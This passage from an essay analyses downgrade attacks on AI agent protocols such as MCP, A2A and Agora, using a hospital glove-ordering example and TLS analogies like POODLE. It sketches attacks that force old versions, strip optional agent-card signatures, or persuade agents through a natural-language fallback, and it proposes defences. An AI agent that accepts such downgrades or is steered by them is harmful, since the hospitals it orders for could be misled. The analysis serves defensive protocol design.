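As browsers did, MCP's new client treats a failure as a sign that the server is old. But it stops after two requests, and the tests don't show that the older handshake is less secure. A forced switch to A2A's version 0.3 might produce only an error, because the formats differ. Agents usually send these messages over TLS, so an attacker would first have to get past that, for example by taking over a company gateway that decrypts the traffic.

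An attacker might gain more by removing an optional protection. A2A version 1.0 counters forged agent cards by letting agents sign them, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), but *AgentRFC* (2026) notes that signing is optional. Someone able to replace a card could leave out the signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards would have no reason to suspect anything. This too is conjecture, but it follows the same pattern as POODLE, in which the attacker makes both sides do without an available protection.

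The TLS 1.3 standard advises designers to prevent attackers from forcing any feature on or off, even one that seems unrelated to security. For example, an attacker who removed the extension that splits the hospitals' pooled delivery could misdirect half of the gloves.

### Conditions for a safe fallback

A fallback has to be safe even when an attacker decides when to trigger it. The rule "each buys for its own hospital" largely meets this condition, because someone who blocks the confirmation of a joint order can make the hospitals lose their discount but can't cause a double order. A supplier that earns more from separate orders would still have a motive to block the confirmation. A better fallback reduces what the agents lose when someone forces them to use it. Natural language, Agora's fallback, is harder to make safe because an attacker can use it to persuade the agents.

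Both agents also need to verify what each offered, including in failed attempts. Each hospital's agent could sign its list of extensions and versions, and both could compare the signed lists before they commit to an order. An agent that retries in a simpler mode should say so and state what it tried first, so that the other agent can object if it supports the richer mode. These checks would have to be in the core, because an attacker could remove them if they were optional.

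Finally, the rules need a way to retire the fallback. Agents could publish a date after which they will refuse an old version, and stop automatic retries before that date. The decision to retire a version should not depend only on how many users remain, since even a rarely used version can endanger everyone, as SSL 3.0 did.

Refusing an old version will cut off some agents that nobody updates, and their owners may be the ones least able to replace them. A small hospital whose agent supports only the old core would have to order gloves by telephone until it could upgrade. For gloves, that is probably better than letting every other hospital's agent accept a version that attackers know how to exploit. The cutoff would be harder to justify for an urgent medicine, so the hospital should have another way to order before its suppliers switch the old version off.
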